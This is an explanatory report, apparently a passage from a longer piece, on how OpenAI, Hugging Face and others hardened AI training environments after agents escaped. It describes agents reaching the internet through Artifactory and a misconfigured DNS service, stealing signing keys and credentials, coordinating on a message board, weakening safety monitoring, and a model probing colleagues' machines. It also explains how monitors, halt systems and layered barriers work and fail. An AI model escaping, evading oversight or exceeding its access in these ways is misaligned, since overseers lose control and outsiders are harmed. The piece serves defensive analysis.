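No court is known to have ordered security changes since July, so the companies have decided for themselves what to fix. OpenAI has changed the most. It removed Artifactory from its research service, disconnected the training of its most capable models from the live internet and built a system for stopping agents quickly. Its first set of new measures failed on 20 September, when another research model reached the internet through a different service.

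### Indirect routes to the internet

In July, Artifactory gave agents a way around OpenAI's block on direct internet connections. Any service that agents can reach is therefore part of the test environment and needs restrictions at least as tight as those on the agents.

In its August plan, OpenAI bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services. These runs may get web content only from a service that holds saved copies. Other research runs may still fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case.

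ExploitGym agents mainly needed software packages, which OpenAI could have copied into an offline store before the test. Agents could still have left each other messages in a shared store, so each run would also have needed its own store or read-only access to a shared one.

JFrog has patched Artifactory, and OpenAI helped it reproduce the flaws and check the fixes. Companies that run their own copies have to install the update themselves. But patches fix only known flaws, and the July agents soon found new ones.

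### Shared and leftover credentials

Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one Artifactory credential, which was enough for agents to start a message board. A shared credential also makes an investigation harder, because investigators can't tell from the login records which run did what. OpenAI could have given each run its own credential that allowed only downloads and expired when the run ended.

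Hugging Face made a similar mistake with more serious results when it used one administrator credential for several clusters. With a separate credential for each cluster, the agents would have needed to steal several.

Companies can keep a server's signing key in separate hardware that signs tokens without revealing the key. Agents stole the signing key from the rebuilt Artifactory server on 13 July, and a second group of agents was still able to use it six days later. OpenAI didn't know about the theft, so it had no particular reason to replace the key. With separate hardware, the first group could have forged tokens only while it controlled the server, and couldn't have left the key behind for other agents to use.

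According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since reduced "standing privileges" (permanent access rights for accounts) and removed services that many runs shared and that agents might be able to break into.

The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found in a public dataset were dangerous because they still worked. An expiry date limits how long an exposed token works, and a platform can search public files for tokens and cancel any it finds. After the attack, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. That helps only if users do so, and the company's disclosure doesn't mention automatic expiry.

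### Untrusted files and open applications

Hugging Face's dataset workers opened files from strangers and had passwords for production systems. A safer worker would have no valuable credentials or connection to the internal network, and would return only the preview. The agents' first crafted file would then have exposed very little, even with the flaw unfixed.

Besides its immediate repairs, Hugging Face tightened its admission controls, the rules that decide which pods a cluster will accept. The old rules had let agents take over 11 nodes. The company hasn't published the new rules or said whether its workers still hold production credentials.

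Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, calls the agents' path through Hugging Face "familiar" and writes that its existing detection rules cover that kind of behavior. Hugging Face's own monitoring also detected the attack, but the alert didn't reach an engineer in time. Hugging Face's change to its paging system addresses that failure more directly than extra detection rules would.

Modal advises customers to protect public applications with a login and limits on outgoing connections, and the hijacked CyberGym application needed at least one of these. Modal isn't known to have changed its rules since July. It could start warning customers whose public applications let anyone run code.

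### Independent layers and large numbers of agents

OpenAI's main security lesson is that each protection should have others behind it that don't depend on it. A made-up example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a test environment has three layers of protection, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

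If all three layers depend on the same service, and that service fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in ten, so the second and third layers add expense without adding protection.

OpenAI's July environment had some of this weakness. Its limits on internet access, the separation between agents, and the supply of genuine target programs all depended on Artifactory, so agents that got control of it could undermine all three.

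OpenAI's August plan puts one set of network controls in the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, so agents that get past the first should still be blocked by the second. The two sets are independent only if no single account can change both. This matters because agents in July repeatedly looked for administrator rights. OpenAI says it has added controls to keep runs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

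Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 is too high for a test with many agents. Suppose each of 1,200 agents, about as many as used the July message board, has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

To reduce this 70% to 1%, OpenAI would have to cut each agent's chance to about 1 in 120,000.

In this example, an average of 1.2 agents would escape on their own. With a message board, the first to escape could share its method with all the others. Blocking communication between agents wouldn't prevent the first escape, but it could keep hundreds of other agents from learning the method and escaping too.

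The 70% figure is only a rough guide to a real test. Agents running the same model tend to try the same things, so their results are less independent, which would usually lower the figure. Agents that share notes can avoid repeating each other's failures, which would raise it.

A large number of escape attempts can also help defenders. If each of 1,200 attempts had even a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, at least one alarm would be almost certain. A company that runs thousands of agents therefore has a good chance of getting an early warning, which is useful only if its staff act on the first alarm.

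### What OpenAI changed in August

Right after the July attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. At a different time, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

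When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many training and test runs of Astra, its next major model, were also waiting to move to more secure environments. Fortune (2026) presented the two-week pause as a response to the July attack. OpenAI also attributed it to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

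The new monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If the finding looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert pages staff, who then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

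OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-use tests involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule would have applied to the July test.

The plan also included tools to stop every run of a given test at once, tools to end runs automatically when nobody answered a page, and automated security tests run by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI was still working on all of these in August.

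The plan also covers training. OpenAI is supplementing the text its models first learn from with material on unauthorized access and harm to outsiders. During reinforcement learning, it wants to penalize unsafe behavior on more kinds of tasks and set thresholds for when staff must step in. It also plans to train agents to resist manipulation through "non-verified channels", such as the July message board, where anyone could post under any name. OpenAI hasn't published results showing how much this training reduces unsafe behavior.

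### The escape of 20 September

The first known failure of these measures came a month after OpenAI announced them. During a training task that involved searching, an agent sent a question to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, is easy to overlook as a way out because computers rely on it constantly.

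The August plan was meant to prevent this kind of escape. OpenAI had designed its controls so that breaking through one service would not be enough to reach the internet, but a single misconfigured service still allowed it. Like Artifactory, that was a supporting service that could pass messages to the outside.

The monitoring worked much faster than in July, when agents had been online for 11.5 days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. This time the system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

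If the 30-minute rule applied, the last step was too slow by OpenAI's own standard. Internet access from a closed training environment looks like a clear breach of a critical boundary, and the alert turned out to be correct. The published accounts don't explain the delay. OpenAI may have sent the alert at a lower priority, or the reviewers may have thought for a while that the activity was permitted.

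OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. This was a much stronger reaction than in early July, when it restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory.

During the pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation be required before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a detailed, evidence-based argument about the risks. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes full ones as an aspiration for AI because each new level of ability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

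### The rules since October

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most capable models without live internet access. It uses saved copies of web pages and simulated versions of the internet instead, according to *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models…* (2026), a news article reposted by Ammon News. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier.

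OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and covers a model's path from training to public release. OpenAI uses three barriers in research. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, a virtual machine separates it from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet.

| Measure | August plan | Rules in November |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None for high-risk runs; live pages for other research runs case by case | No live internet when training the most capable models |
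| Monitoring | Tool-using training and tests of models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | All research use of the most capable models, and all internal use with tools |
| Stopping a run | Staff pause it if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | Automatic stop if monitors detect internet access; output ends within 35 seconds of a halt order |
| Testing the barriers | Automated tests in development | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out |
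| Moving a model to wider use | More alignment tests planned | A safety review of both the model and its safeguards |

The 35-second halt comes from OpenAI's Control Room system. Every time a job requests more model output, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitor or a person has marked the job to be stopped, the request fails. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their programs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

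Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most capable models, and the company is extending it to others. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system goes down. Agents therefore can't keep running by disabling it, but an ordinary fault could halt a lot of research.

Being able to stop a model quickly makes little difference if people take hours to decide to do it. On 20 September, almost all of the delay came between the start of the human review and the stop. The automatic stop for internet access should help more, as long as the monitors detect that access. OpenAI also has to protect the monitors, because agents had twice weakened its safety monitoring, as it disclosed in October. Stopping the model doesn't remove programs it has left on other machines or cancel stolen keys.

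OpenAI has tested its new barriers with its own strongest models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the findings, which include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The July agents had done all three. Finding such gaps in a deliberate test is better than finding them during training, but the results show that the stronger environment still had gaps.

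Nearly everything known about these measures comes from OpenAI, and no outside organization has published a test of the new environment. The September escape tested the August measures in a situation OpenAI had not planned, so it is useful evidence.

### The cost of isolation

Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic. An agent trained only on saved and simulated pages may behave differently on the live internet, where sites change and other people respond. It may also detect that its environment is artificial. This loss of realism is a serious problem for tests of web browsing or online research, but it matters much less for ExploitGym, where the July agents used the internet mostly to get around the test.

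Agents also need tools, and researchers need to work with the agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that disconnecting data centers from the internet would require research teams to be "embedded inside of data centers in Iowa or wherever else". He doubted that the safety benefit would make this worthwhile for a company acting alone. Ammon News also quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who complained in September that almost every post they wrote drew comments about sandboxes or unplugging the model.

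A few weeks later, OpenAI adopted much of what those commenters wanted. Its rule seems less strict than the separation Adler described, because it cuts off the models' access but doesn't appear to require researchers to move into the data centers. Anthropic also has limits, so OpenAI isn't acting entirely alone. Still, OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its research, so competition could push companies to relax such rules later.

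### Help for defenders

Safety filters on commercial models can block people who are responding to an attack. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM 5.2 for this reason. It has reported the problem to the companies concerned, but removing the filters would also help attackers.

OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, a program that gives vetted security specialists access to stronger hacking abilities. This could help a company that has already been approved, but one that applies during an attack may lose hours it can't spare. Even an approved company would have to send the attackers' data, possibly including its own stolen passwords, to an outside provider. Hugging Face's advice that companies prepare their own model therefore still makes sense.

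### Isolation and the agents' behavior

A secure sandbox limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't make the agent respect its restrictions. Isolation gives developers time to find and correct misbehavior before release, but they waste that time if training keeps rewarding agents for getting around obstacles.

OpenAI argues the other side in its November paper. It says that, given the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring during training. It also cites the scale of some research as a reason for strict controls. In one case, 10,000 agents worked together on a mathematical problem about fluid motion.

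But OpenAI can't keep a useful model isolated. Before a public release, its employees start using the model in their daily work, and the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Once employees are using the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring than on isolation.

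Monitoring can catch a lot of misbehavior at that stage, but it doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, after finding that something it had been using was gone, the model began exploring other running machines and tried, without success, to get into some that belonged to other employees.
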